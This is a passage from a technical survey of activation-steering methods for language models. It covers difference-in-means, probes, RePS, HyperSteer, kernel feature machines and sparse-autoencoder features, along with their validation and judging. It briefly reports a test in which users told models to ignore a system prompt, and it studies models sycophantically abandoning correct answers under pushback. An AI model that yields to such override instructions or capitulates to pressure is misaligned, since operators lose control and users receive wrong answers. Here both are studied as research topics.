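With few examples, a direction can seem to detect a behavior well even when it doesn't. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction that predicts when a model will abandon a correct answer. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and then pushed back in one of four ways, such as "Are you sure?" The models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 42% and 43% of cases. The researchers recorded the activations just before each second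 answer and took the difference in means between cases where the model switched and cases where it kept its answer.

In a pilot with 52 replies to 13 questions, Qwen's direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the replies used to compute it, but 0.53 on questions left out of the calculation. Each activation contained 1,536 numbers, and with so many numbers and so few examples, a mean difference can separate almost any two groups used to compute it.

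Aamir and Bin Adil designed a validation protocol based on this experience. They hold out all replies to the same question together, because these replies share most of their text and training on some could inflate the score on the others. They also repeat the whole procedure 20 times with shuffled labels to see how high a meaningless direction can score. To check that the method can find a direction at all, they run it on a difference that the model certainly represents, between prompts with and without pushback. A direction passes if it reaches an AUROC of 0.70, a threshold they fixed in advance, and scores more than two standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels.

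With 355 replies from Qwen and 313 from Llama, neither model's direction passed:

| Model | AUROC on the same questions | AUROC on new questions | Upper limit from shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.623 | 0.582 | 0.574 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.708 | 0.548 | 0.581 |

The test with and without pushback gave an AUROC of 1.000 in both models, so the procedure can detect an obvious difference. The test was very easy, since prompts with pushback are also longer. The comparison with shuffled labels is more informative about weak signals, and Aamir and Bin Adil calculate that an AUROC of about 0.62 to 0.65 would have been clearly distinguishable from the shuffled-label results.

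They planned to intervene on the models only if a direction passed, and none did, so they ran no steering experiment. The negative result covers only reading one token's activation in two very small models. Passing the protocol wouldn't show that a vector steers well either, since a vector can detect a concept without steering the model well. The protocol is useful because it can catch a spurious vector before anyone spends hours searching for a good steering strength.

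The same checks work for a narrow concept like the Golden Gate Bridge. A researcher could leave whole subjects, such as travel or engineering, out of the data used to find the direction, then test the direction on those subjects. If it works only on travel writing, it probably represents travel more than the bridge.

### What AxBench misses about neighbouring concepts

AxBench uses hard negatives when it tests detection. To make them, a language model lists words related to the concept, picks those with more than one meaning, and writes texts that use a meaning unrelated to the concept. For baseball, such a text might describe a bat hanging in a cave. A detector that responds to the word "bat" would wrongly flag it.

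The steering test has no hard negatives. Its judge checks for the target concept but not for related ones, so a vector for bridges in general could do well as a vector for the Golden Gate Bridge. Asked for a weekend plan, the steered model might suggest walks across the Golden Gate Bridge, the Bay Bridge and the Brooklyn Bridge. The answer contains the target, follows the instruction and reads well, so it could score 2 on all three. Adding AxBench's hard negatives to the test would not fully solve this, because they test confusion between meanings of a word, and the Bay Bridge is a related concept rather than another meaning of the same word.

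Yang and colleagues' broader set of tests has the same limitation, because a vector could make a model mention bridges all over California without affecting its mathematical ability, safety or truthfulness.

### A test for spillover

A direct test of whether steering is specific to the target concept would score the same answers for both the target and related concepts. For the Golden Gate Bridge, the related concepts could be the Bay Bridge, the Brooklyn Bridge and Alcatraz. The test could also include an unrelated subject such as baseball. The written definition of the target already lists most of the related concepts, since it has to specify what does not count.

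The instructions should make it possible to detect both increases and decreases in mentions of each neighbour. Most should have no connection with bridges, so that a mention of the Bay Bridge is a side effect of steering. Others should be directly about the neighbours. If a user asks how long the Bay Bridge is and the steered model gives the length of the Golden Gate Bridge, steering has suppressed a neighbour. Questions about dinner would never reveal this, because the unsteered model doesn't mention the Bay Bridge when answering them.

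The researcher would then collect answers from the model unsteered, with the target vector, with each neighbour's vector, with random vectors of the same length, and with a prompt about the target. A judge would score each answer separately for each concept, without knowing how the model produced it. The figures below, invented to show how to read the results, give the share of answers to unrelated questions that mention each bridge and the share that still address the question.

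| Condition | Golden Gate Bridge | Bay Bridge | Brooklyn Bridge | Addresses the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Random vectors | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| Prompt | 80% | 9% | 1% | 95% |
| Vector A | 80% | 11% | 2% | 88% |
| Vector B | 80% | 46% | 31% | 88% |

AxBench could give vectors A and B the same score, even though only A is specific to the Golden Gate Bridge. There are sometimes good reasons to mention neighbouring concepts such as the Bay Bridge when writing about the Golden Gate Bridge, and prompting gives a baseline rate of 9% for these mentions. Vector A's 11% is therefore hardly a fault, but the same reasons can't explain vector B's 46%.

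The random vectors show how much damage comes from adding any vector of that size. In the table, they account for most of the fall in answers that address the question. The researcher should use many of them, since a single random vector might have an unusual effect. Yang and colleagues use a better control. They split the training examples at random and take the difference between the two groups' averages. This vector has no consistent connection with the concept but still comes from differences between real texts. It tends to be short, so it has to be lengthened to match the vector under test.

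Testing vectors for neighbouring concepts shows whether the method can steer toward each one separately. If the Bay Bridge vector produces the same mixture of bridges as the Golden Gate vector, both are steering toward bridges in general.

Side effects usually grow with steering strength, so comparing a weak vector with a strong one would favour the weak one because it does less. The table therefore compares methods at the strength where each produces the target in 80% of answers. A fuller comparison would repeat the test at several strengths. Vennemeyer and colleagues' selectivity ratio could then summarise each row, if the individual changes appear beside it.

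This test also needs more answers per concept than AxBench collects. Five test instructions are enough to compare methods when the results are averaged over 500 concepts, but for a single vector, one answer changes the rate by 20 percentage points. If the true rate is 10%, the standard error is 3 points with 100 answers and 1.5 points with 400. Reliably telling 11% from 9% would take several thousand answers, but a few dozen would be enough to tell 46% from 9%.

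### How far to trust the judge

All of these scores depend on a language model judging the answers correctly. AxBench relies especially heavily on GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the training answers and steering prompts and also assigned the scores. A judge might give higher scores to text that resembles its own, which would favour prompting and any method trained on its answers. Such a bias has not been measured, but AxBench's design can't rule it out. Yang and colleagues used training answers from a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and still found no activation method with a better balance than prompting. However, GPT-4o-mini still judged whether the concept was present.

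The scale from 0 to 2 is also coarse. An answer that mentions baseball naturally once could get the same score as one that does so three times. When the concept score could be either 0 or 1, that choice determines whether an otherwise perfect answer gets 0 or 1.5 overall. Averaging over 500 concepts removes most of this noise, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias toward high scores.

Searching a steered model's output for words is not a safe substitute for having a language model judge it. Aamir and Bin Adil first checked whether the model's second answer contained the correct name, Mars, so they counted "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" as sticking with Mars. When a language model judged the final answer instead, the measured rate of giving in rose by about 18 percentage points in Qwen and 24 in Llama. For a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a word search would count "I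 won't mention the Golden Gate Bridge" as a success. Word search is safe when the target is an exact marker such as "hooray".

In an early run, the judge appeared to rate all of Qwen's first answers correct, which is implausible for such a small model. The program that read its verdicts searched for the word "CORRECT", which is also part of "INCORRECT". Aamir and Bin Adil noticed the error because none of the 200 answers had been marked wrong. They had saved the answers, so they could fix the program and rescore them in minutes without running the model again.

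They checked borderline verdicts by hand but did not compare the judge with a full set of human labels. Xu and colleagues made that comparison for SteerEval and found close agreement, especially on exact markers, but their result applies to their own judge and scoring guide. A judge that rates enthusiasm accurately may still confuse the Golden Gate Bridge with the Bay Bridge.

For a spillover test, people should label a sample of answers from every condition, including the random vectors. Labelling only unsteered answers would make the judge look more accurate than it is, because strong steering can produce garbled text that is harder to judge. If the judge finds the Bay Bridge in 5% of garbled answers where people find none, a 5% spillover from the target vector may be judge error.

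## Building a direction from labelled examples

Whether a vector for the Golden Gate Bridge also makes the model mention the Bay Bridge depends heavily on the examples used to build it. Training a vector can make better use of the examples than taking their mean difference, but no method can learn a distinction that is absent from the examples.

### Choosing the examples

Positive examples should share as little as possible apart from the concept. For the Golden Gate Bridge, they could include a travel article, a recipe, a complaint letter and a maths problem that all mention the bridge. Negative examples should match the positive ones in tone, length and format.

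For each concept, AxBench used GPT-4o-mini to write 72 answers containing the concept, at less than $0.00006 each. The Gemma model that was to be steered wrote the 72 negative examples, which answered other questions and were the same for every concept. The two sets therefore differ in which model wrote them as well as in the concept. If the concept concerned code, all the positive examples answered coding questions, but only about 15% of the negative ones did. The mean difference between the sets contains some of GPT-4o-mini's style and, for a coding concept, a good deal of code in general. This may be one reason difference-in-means steered so poorly on AxBench.

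A classifier that only counted words detected the concepts in AxBench with an AUROC of 0.914, close to the 0.942 of difference-in-means. Wu and colleagues say that the classifier exploits statistical biases in model-written text. Training the same kind of classifier on a new set of examples is a useful way to check them. For the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, the examples are probably sound if the most heavily weighted words are "Golden" and "Gate". Words like "delightful" and "overall" would show that the examples with the concept differ in style from those without it.

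The hardest differences to remove are those between the target and its siblings, such as other bridges. Suppose that texts about the Golden Gate Bridge raise four features of the activation, all at right angles: the bridge itself by 2, bridges in general by 2, San Francisco Bay by 2, and a cheerful tone by 1. Each sibling bridge has a feature of its own, which its texts raise by 2. The choice of negative examples then determines what else the mean difference contains:

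| Negative examples | What the vector contains besides the target | Cosine with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated texts, neutral tone | Bridges, the Bay, cheerfulness | 0.55 |
| Unrelated texts, cheerful tone | Bridges, the Bay | 0.58 |
| Bay Bridge texts, cheerful tone | A push away from the Bay Bridge | 0.71 |
| Half unrelated, half about four Bay Area bridges, all cheerful | Half as much of bridges and the Bay, slight pushes away from the four | 0.80 |
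| Texts about four Bay Area bridges, cheerful tone | Weak pushes away from each of the four | 0.89 |

Matching the tone helps only a little here, because most of the unwanted content is the general subject. Using the Bay Bridge as the only sibling removes that content, but it also pushes away from the Bay Bridge as strongly as toward the target. Using n siblings spreads this push among them, and the cosine becomes 1/√(1 + 1/n).

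The pairs can be simple. Replacing "Golden Gate" with "Dumbarton" in "We cycled over the Golden Gate Bridge before lunch" gives a negative example with almost the same tone and length. But the model may have no strong feature for this one bridge and may represent it mostly as a famous bridge in San Francisco. Sibling examples would then cancel most of what is needed for steering. The mixed set in the table is a reasonable starting point because it keeps some of the general subject, and a spillover test can show whether it keeps too much.

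### Principal components and probes

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the positive examples alone, after subtracting their average. All the texts contain the concept, so the direction in which they differ most may reflect their topic or format. This method scored 0.105 out of 2 for steering, less than half the score of difference-in-means.

Principal component analysis works much better on the differences between positive and negative examples. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* randomly paired positive and negative examples, subtracted one activation from the other in each pair, and took the main direction of the differences. This direction is close to the average difference when all the differences share a large component. On the paper's 512 concepts, principal components and difference-in-means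 steered almost equally well, at 73.8% and 74.4%. Both methods need only the recorded activations and simple arithmetic.

A linear probe is a classifier trained to recognise the concept. For each token, it multiplies the activation h by a weight vector w, turns the result into a probability p, and adjusts w to reduce the cross-entropy:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where p = σ(h · w)

Here y is 1 for a token from a positive text and 0 otherwise, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training takes little compute because it doesn't run the language model again after recording the activations. The trained weight vector becomes the steering vector.

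In AxBench, the probe had a detection AUROC of 0.940 but a steering score of only 0.098. A probe can detect a concept well but steer poorly because it gives more weight to reliable differences than to large ones. Suppose the concept raises one feature by 4 and another by 0.4. The first feature otherwise varies between texts with a standard deviation of 4, and the second with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the features vary independently, the best linear classifier divides each difference by the feature's variance, which gives weights of 0.25 and 40. The mean difference, (4, 0.4), points mostly along the first feature, while the probe points almost entirely along the second, which may have little influence on what the model writes.

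Probes sometimes do better than this. On the 512 concepts, logistic regression, the same kind of probe, averaged 69.7% when each method used the token that looked best at each layer. When all the methods took their activations from the same fixed token, logistic regression did slightly better than difference-in-means at each of the four tokens tested.

### Training a vector on the model's output

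A supervised steering vector avoids the gap between recognising and producing a concept by training on the output directly. The researchers add a vector w to the activations, run the model on an instruction x, and adjust w to make the positive answer y more likely:

loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | earlier tokens, x, h + w)

The sum runs over the tokens of the answer. Training needs only positive examples, but each step has to run the model and calculate how changing w would affect the output. The method came last in AxBench, with an average steering score of 0.026.

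ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, trains one vector to detect and steer at the same time. It first computes a reading for every token, aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ · w), which is zero when the activation points away from the vector. It then takes the average of the k highest readings as the steering strength and adds that multiple of w to every token. The joint objective is:

loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | earlier tokens, x, steered) + λ Σ |aᵢ|

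The first term rewards a vector that makes the answer more likely, as before. But the strength now comes from the vector's own readings, so w also has to respond to the text. The second sum penalises readings on tokens outside the top k, which encourages high readings on a few tokens and readings near zero on the rest. λ sets the weight of this penalty. If the readings on five tokens are 0, 1, 6, 4 and 0.5, and k is 2, the strength is (6 + 4)/2 = 5 and the penalty is 1.5λ.

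ReFT-r1 detected concepts about as well as difference-in-means. Its outputs also expressed the concept more strongly than those of the other steering methods at every level of relevance to the instruction. But each vector had to be trained separately, and the method's score on Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.630 at layer 20 to 0.401 at layer 31.

These results seemed to show that a vector needs the detection term to steer well. The later RePS experiments suggest otherwise.

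### RePS

RePS trains on pairs of answers to the same instruction, one containing the concept (yᶜ) and one ordinary (y). In the RePS paper, Wu and colleagues used 72 such pairs per concept. They compare how likely the two answers are while the vector is active:

Δ⁺ = (β/|yᶜ|) log p(yᶜ | x, steered) − (1/|y|) log p(y | x, steered)

Dividing by the lengths |yᶜ| and |y| stops the method from favouring an answer just because it is short. The weight β is the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities in the unsteered model or 1, whichever is larger, so the least natural answers get the most weight. For example, if the ordinary answer has a log-probability of −40 and the answer about the Golden Gate Bridge has −70, β is 30.

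A second comparison, Δ⁻, uses the same pair after removing the component along w from the activations. Here the ordinary answer should win. The full objective is:

loss = −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

Adding the vector should therefore produce the concept, and removing its direction should suppress it. BiPO, an earlier preference method, measures each answer's probability relative to the unsteered model. Wu and colleagues argue that this comparison keeps the steered model too close to its usual behaviour, because the unsteered model is very unlikely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming.

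The comparison used each objective to train a single fixed vector. The Gemma-2 column averages scores over the four combinations of model and layer from AxBench. The larger Gemma-3 models gave longer answers and were tested on 100 concepts, so their scores aren't comparable with those in the Gemma-2 column.

| Method | Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised vector, original AxBench version | 0.03 | – | – |
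| BiPO | 0.19 | – | – |
| Supervised vector, retrained | 0.65 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| RePS | 0.72 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| Prompting | 0.89 | 1.49 | 1.55 |

The largest improvement comes from retraining the supervised vector, which uses neither preference pairs nor a detection term. AxBench trained the vector at one strength but tested it at many others. For the RePS paper, Wu and colleagues sampled a random strength at each training step, so the vector had to work over a range. They also searched for good training settings, running 72 trials per method on the smaller models and 168 on the larger ones. The table doesn't show the effect of each change separately, but together they matter far more than the choice between RePS and the supervised objective, which makes little difference on the larger models.

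More flexible interventions did not help on the larger models. LoReFT, which can change activations in several directions at four layers, scored only 0.436 on Gemma-3-27B with RePS and 0.129 with the supervised objective. Wu and colleagues think a more thorough search for settings might raise these scores.

Training a vector to suppress a concept is useful when users try to override instructions. In one test, users told the model to ignore a system prompt that banned a kind of output, such as a particular format. On Gemma-3-12B, suppression with the RePS vector scored 0.870 out of 2, while the system prompt scored 0.427 in the better of two placements. Without such attacks, prompting suppressed concepts better than the vector did.

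SteerEval showed that RePS has trouble with exact markers on some models. Its pairs also don't train the vector to separate sibling concepts, because the losing answer is an ordinary one. No losing answer is about the Bay Bridge, for example, so training doesn't penalize the vector for promoting bridges in general. The objective would work equally well with sibling answers as the losing ones, so the obvious way to adapt RePS to a narrow target such as one bridge is to replace some of the ordinary answers with answers about other bridges, though this needs testing.

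### HyperSteer

All the methods so far make one vector at a time. *HyperSteer* trains a network to produce a vector from a description of any concept, such as "references to legal terminology". The network starts as a copy of the model it will steer, with some of the last layers removed. For Gemma-2-2B, the largest version of the network has about as many parameters as the model.

Training uses the supervised objective across about 16,000 concepts with 72 examples each, or more than a million examples in all. The researchers tried three versions. One reads only the description, another also reads the user's prompt, and the third reads the model's activations on that prompt. These are the AxBench scores at layer 20:

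| Input to the network | 2B, trained concepts | 2B, new concepts | 9B, trained concepts | 9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| Description and prompt | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| Description and activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |

Only the first version produces a fixed vector for each concept. On the smaller model, it scores 0.373 on new concepts, about twice as high as difference-in-means, without seeing any examples of them. But much of HyperSteer's success comes from adapting the vector to each prompt. This also makes vectors for different concepts more alike, which the researchers attribute to shared wording and structure in the prompts, so part of each adapted vector reflects the prompt rather than the concept.

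The cost per concept depends on how many concepts share the training. A ReFT-r1 vector takes about 666 trillion arithmetic operations. The researchers measured how much training the third version of HyperSteer needed to match ReFT-r1's loss on ten concepts, and fitted this curve to the cost per concept, in trillions of operations:

cost = 87.7 + 1,521 e^(−0.0034c)

Here c is the number of training concepts. The formula gives about 1,560 for 10 concepts and about 140 for 1,000. The result matches the compute for ReFT-r1 at roughly 280 concepts. Training on all 16,000 concepts would still take as much total compute as training about 2,100 separate ReFT-r1 vectors.

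A model steered with HyperSteer sometimes follows the instruction but leaves out the concept, and sometimes it neither follows the instruction nor includes the concept. The range of concepts HyperSteer can handle depends on the AxBench concept labels, which served as its training descriptions. It also uses no negative examples, so nothing in training discourages it from producing closely related concepts. The researchers got higher scores when they trained on GPT-4o-mini's answers than on Gemma's own, and suspect that GPT-4o-mini, which was also the judge, may favour its own style.

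### Learning features with a kernel

Training on the output takes a lot of compute because every step runs the language model. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) instead trained a more powerful classifier on recorded activations, using as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. A later version of the work appeared in *Science* in February 2026.

Their classifier, a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), predicts whether an activation contains the concept by comparing it with the labelled examples. Nearby examples count most. The RFM then asks, at each example, which small change to the activation would alter the prediction fastest. That direction is the gradient. It multiplies each gradient by itself to form a matrix and averages the matrices:

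M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

In the next round, the RFM uses M to measure distances, so differences in the important directions count for more. After several rounds, the top eigenvector of M, the direction that affects the predictions most, becomes the steering vector.

Suppose the gradients at two examples are (3, 1) and (3, −1). Averaging their outer products cancels the off-diagonal terms, which have opposite signs, and leaves 9 for the first direction and 1 for the second. The top eigenvector is therefore (1, 0). In the next round, a difference along the first direction counts three times as much as an equal difference along the second. An eigenvector has no preferred sign, so the researchers choose the sign that matches the labels.

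Unlike a linear probe, the RFM can learn a curved boundary between positive and negative examples. Beaglehole and colleagues make one vector for each layer and add them all simultaneously. The method never trains on the steered output, so it can still find vectors that help recognise a concept but don't make the model produce it.

The attention-guided successor also trains an RFM, but on different data. Each example is a short statement, such as "Life is what you make of it", with a question asking for the model's thoughts. Half of the 400 examples begin with a prefix that evokes the concept, such as an instruction to personify someone afraid of marriage. The researchers record activations at the end of the prompt, before the model answers.

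Several tokens mark the start of the model's turn, and at each layer the successor uses whichever one attends most to the prefix. It also replaces the label 1 with the amount of attention from that token to the prefix. These soft labels reflect how strongly the concept is active. A prefix about a fear of snakes matters much more when the question is "What is your greatest fear?" than when it is about the colour of the sky.

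The negative prompts have no prefix, so the vector may also contain the general effect of playing a character. Giving the negative prompts a prefix about a related concept, such as a fear of spiders, would remove much of this effect.

### Scores on 512 concepts

The benchmark for both methods has roughly 100 concepts in each of five classes. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* gives examples, including a fear of buttons, expertise as a medievalist, a boastful mood, a love of Kuala Lumpur, and the persona of Ada Lovelace. The steered model answers five questions per concept, and GPT-4o accepts or rejects each answer. The table gives the average percentage of answers accepted for Llama-3.1-8B. Beaglehole and colleagues used the fixed token.

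| Class | RFM, fixed token | Difference-in-means, chosen token | RFM, chosen token | RFM, chosen token and soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 10.3 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 91.5 |
| Expertise | 54.7 | 61.0 | 78.6 | 96.5 |
| Personas | 62.5 | 60.2 | 62.7 | 93.6 |
| Moods | 99.0 | 97.8 | 99.0 | 96.9 |
| Places | 20.0 | 77.3 | 77.9 | 95.6 |
| Average | 49.3 | 74.4 | 78.2 | 94.8 |

With the fixed token, personas seem much easier to steer toward than fears or places. With the chosen token and ordinary labels, personas are the hardest class, and with soft labels the classes are within about five points of one another. Fears and places were apparently hard because the vectors came from the wrong token. These results are evidence against the idea that a narrow subject is inherently harder to steer toward than a character.

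However, the comparison with persona vectors is loose. The benchmark's personas are individual people. Its moods are closer to broad traits, but almost every method steers toward them easily. The persona result also differs from that of Bas and Novak, who had little success steering the same model toward public figures. They added a vector at one layer, whereas this method adds one at nearly every layer, and the two tests score answers differently.

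The percentages overstate how well the method works when a user has to choose one steering strength in advance. Each question's score is the best result across several strengths, ten for soft labels and six for ordinary ones. If each strength worked 30% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of six would work 88% of the time and at least one of ten 97%. Real outcomes are not independent, so the inflation is probably smaller.

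The extra strengths don't explain the advantage of soft labels. When both versions used the same range, ordinary labels averaged about 78% and soft labels about 95%. But the score of ordinary labels for places fell from 78% to 73% with the wider range, which apparently includes all the original strengths. Trying more strengths can't make the best result worse, so the answers or judgements must have varied between runs. A gap as small as the four points between difference-in-means and the RFM may therefore mean little.

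Soft labels also did worse on one larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, where they reduced the average from 83.0% to 72.5%. The two kinds of label performed equally well there only with three times as much data. On Llama-3.3-70B, soft labels helped with either amount of data.

The questions make the task easier than AxBench's. When the target is a fear, the model is asked what the scariest thing in the world is, so the answer only has to name the right fear. The benchmark has no separate score for fluency or for siblings. In one of the successor's examples of improved steering, the target is a fear of bacteria, and the model says it fears tapeworms. That is closer to the target than the answer from the fixed token, but it is still a sibling.

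### Choosing a method

Difference-in-means is enough for a concept that affects the whole answer. For moods, it came within about a point of the best method, and it needs no training. It is also a sensible first attempt at a narrow concept. If it fails, better negative examples and a different token are worth trying before a more complex method. On the 512 concepts, changing the token raised the difference-in-means score from 42.1% to 74.4%, whereas switching to the RFM with the same labels added 7 points at the fixed token and 4 at the chosen one.

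Training on the output is a better choice than difference-in-means when the concept has to appear in answers to unrelated questions, or when the output must contain an exact marker, which difference-in-means almost never produced. On AxBench, RePS averaged three times the score of difference-in-means, though the poorly matched examples may exaggerate the gap. The supervised objective with random strengths is nearly as good on larger models and needs only positive answers. Preference pairs are worth the extra work when siblings are a problem, because the researcher can put siblings in the rejected answers.

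The RFM with soft labels suits a concept that a short prefix can reliably turn on. It avoids repeated runs of a large model during training, but the results on Llama-3.1-70B give a reason to compare both kinds of label. A linear probe is better used for detection. HyperSteer makes sense for a service that needs vectors for hundreds of concepts or for new ones on request, but for the Golden Gate Bridge alone it would take far more compute than training a single vector.

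## Steering with sparse autoencoder features and built-in concept vectors

Unlike difference-in-means and RePS, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labelled examples of the target. It learns thousands or millions of directions from ordinary text, and the researcher searches them for one that matches the concept. Someone still has to work out what each direction represents, and a convincing label can be wrong about how the direction affects the model's output.

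### How an SAE takes an activation apart

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a list of feature values, and a decoder, which uses those values to rebuild the activation. The encoder has a vector eᵢ and an offset bᵢ for each feature i:

fᵢ(h) = max(0, eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

A feature with a negative result gets the value zero and counts as inactive. The decoder multiplies each value by the feature's decoder vector dᵢ and adds the results to a constant vector b:

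ĥ = b + Σ fᵢ(h) dᵢ

Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(h) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second term grows with every active feature, so the SAE learns to use only a few features at a time.

Suppose h = (3, 4) and three features have the decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length one. The SAE can rebuild h exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the single feature because its penalty is smaller. Researchers hope such a feature will match a concept people recognise, but the loss doesn't measure whether it does.

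*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained three SAEs this way on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. They had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations explained at least 65% of the variance in the real ones. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 65% of the features in the largest SAE never fired, compared with 2% in the smallest. This left about 12 million working features in the largest SAE and 1 million in the smallest.

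### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

One feature in the largest SAE fired most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues labelled it from those texts, then had a language model rate how well the label fitted about 1,000 activations. The label fitted the strong activations closely, but the feature also fired more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. It fired on images of the bridge and on descriptions of it in other languages too, although the SAE was trained only on text.

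The simplest way to steer with a feature is to add its decoder vector, h′ = h + αd. Templeton and colleagues instead clamped the feature, which means fixing its value at a chosen number c. They rebuilt the activation with the new value and added back whatever the SAE had failed to capture. Everything else cancels, which leaves:

h′ = h + (c − f(h)) d

Clamping therefore also adds the decoder vector d, but the amount depends on the token. If c is 50, a token where the feature is inactive receives 50d, and one where the feature is already 5 receives 45d.

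When the researchers clamped the feature to ten times its highest natural value, Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *golden gate claude*, an announcement from the same week, describes replies that turned to the bridge. The demonstration made SAE steering well known, but it is better evidence of the method's strength than of its precision. Steering changed how the model described itself as well as what it talked about, and a few striking replies aren't enough to measure how often it would also bring up the Bay Bridge.

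The blog post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to labeling the feature "Golden Gate Bridge" because, by Anthropic's own ratings, the text at a median activation was irrelevant to the bridge. The post accepts that the feature does correspond to the bridge at very high values. Steering pushed it far above its natural range, so the objection matters most for anyone using the feature as a detector.

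A later edition of the paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), also describes a more careful check of a label, which compared the concept with related ones and tested both what activates the feature and what the feature produces. The feature fired when a Python program misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". It fired on the same mistake in two other programming languages but not in an English sentence, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It also fired on division by zero, so it covered more than misspelled code. When the researchers steered with the feature, clamping it to three times its maximum made the model invent an error message for correct code, and clamping it to a large negative value made the model ignore a real bug.

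### When one concept has several features

A larger SAE often splits a feature that a smaller one keeps whole. For example, a feature for mathematics may become separate features for algebra and geometry. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found such a split in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, where one feature fires on words starting with lowercase "l" and another on words starting with uppercase "L".

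Chanin and colleagues detect splits with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a feature's firings that are correct) and recall (the share of cases it catches). Suppose that 60 of 100 words starting with L are lowercase and that the lowercase feature catches exactly those. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.6, so its F1 is 2 × 0.6/1.6, or 0.75. Adding an uppercase feature that catches the other 40 raises F1 to 1. They count a split whenever one more feature raises F1 by more than 0.03.

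Someone who steers with only the lowercase feature may miss part of the intended concept. But splitting can help with narrow targets, because someone steering toward algebra needs a feature more specific than one for all of mathematics. Whether splitting helps depends on whether the SAE divides the concept where the researcher would.

### When a specific feature absorbs a general one

Absorption is harder to notice. In another Gemma-2-2B SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S but didn't fire on "short". A separate feature for "short" fired instead and supplied the first-letter information.

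The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose that "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and the rest of the meaning of "short" has the direction (0, 1). Representing the word with two separate features, each with a value of 1, adds 2λ to the loss. A single feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) and a value of 1.41 reconstructs the same activation but adds only 1.41λ. The SAE can therefore lower its loss by putting the S direction into the "short" feature and switching the general feature off for that word.

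The measurements fit this account. The "short" feature had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for the initial S, about a fifth of the general feature's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the general feature normally is on S words, so it contributed a similar amount in the S direction. Removing the feature strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but removing only the part of it outside the S direction had no significant effect.

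They also trained a small SAE on artificial activations with four known features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge may have absorbed part of the general direction for bridges, just as a feature for "short" can absorb part of the direction for words starting with S. Adding the feature's decoder vector could then also make the model more likely to mention the Bay Bridge, even if the feature fires only on the Golden Gate Bridge. A larger SAE is more likely to have a feature for one particular bridge, but that feature is also more likely to have absorbed part of a more general direction.

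### When a feature fires on a concept but does not produce it

Steering with a feature can promote a different concept from the one the feature detects. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, give the example of a Gemma-2-2B feature that fires on the names of months. They generated 896 short texts while steering with it and compared the average feature activity with that of unsteered texts. Steering increased the activity of features for the digit two, the space before a number, and the last digit of a year. The month feature fires only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", and a year often comes next, so steering with it promoted years rather than months.

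Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) found less predictable mismatches in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers steered with 29 features related to social bias and political views, and tested each on questions about many kinds of bias. As its steering factor went from −5 to 5, a feature that fires on discussions of gender bias raised the gender-bias score by 10% and the age-bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions did not drop much within that range, so measuring it would not have revealed these side effects.

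These tests used multiple-choice questions with ten sampled answers to each, so small differences mean little. In preliminary experiments, prompts also had off-target effects comparable to those of features. The results are evidence against choosing a feature by its label alone, but they don't show that prompts are more selective than features.

### Choosing a feature by its effect on the output

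*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that many poor results come from steering with features that mainly detect what is in the input. Its method starts by passing a feature's decoder vector through the model's final step, as if the vector were a complete activation. This ranks every token in the vocabulary, and the top 20 indicate what the feature should make the model write.

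The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that are also in this list. To find the output score, the researchers steer strongly with the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look up the best-ranked of the 20 tokens:

output score = (1 − r/V) p

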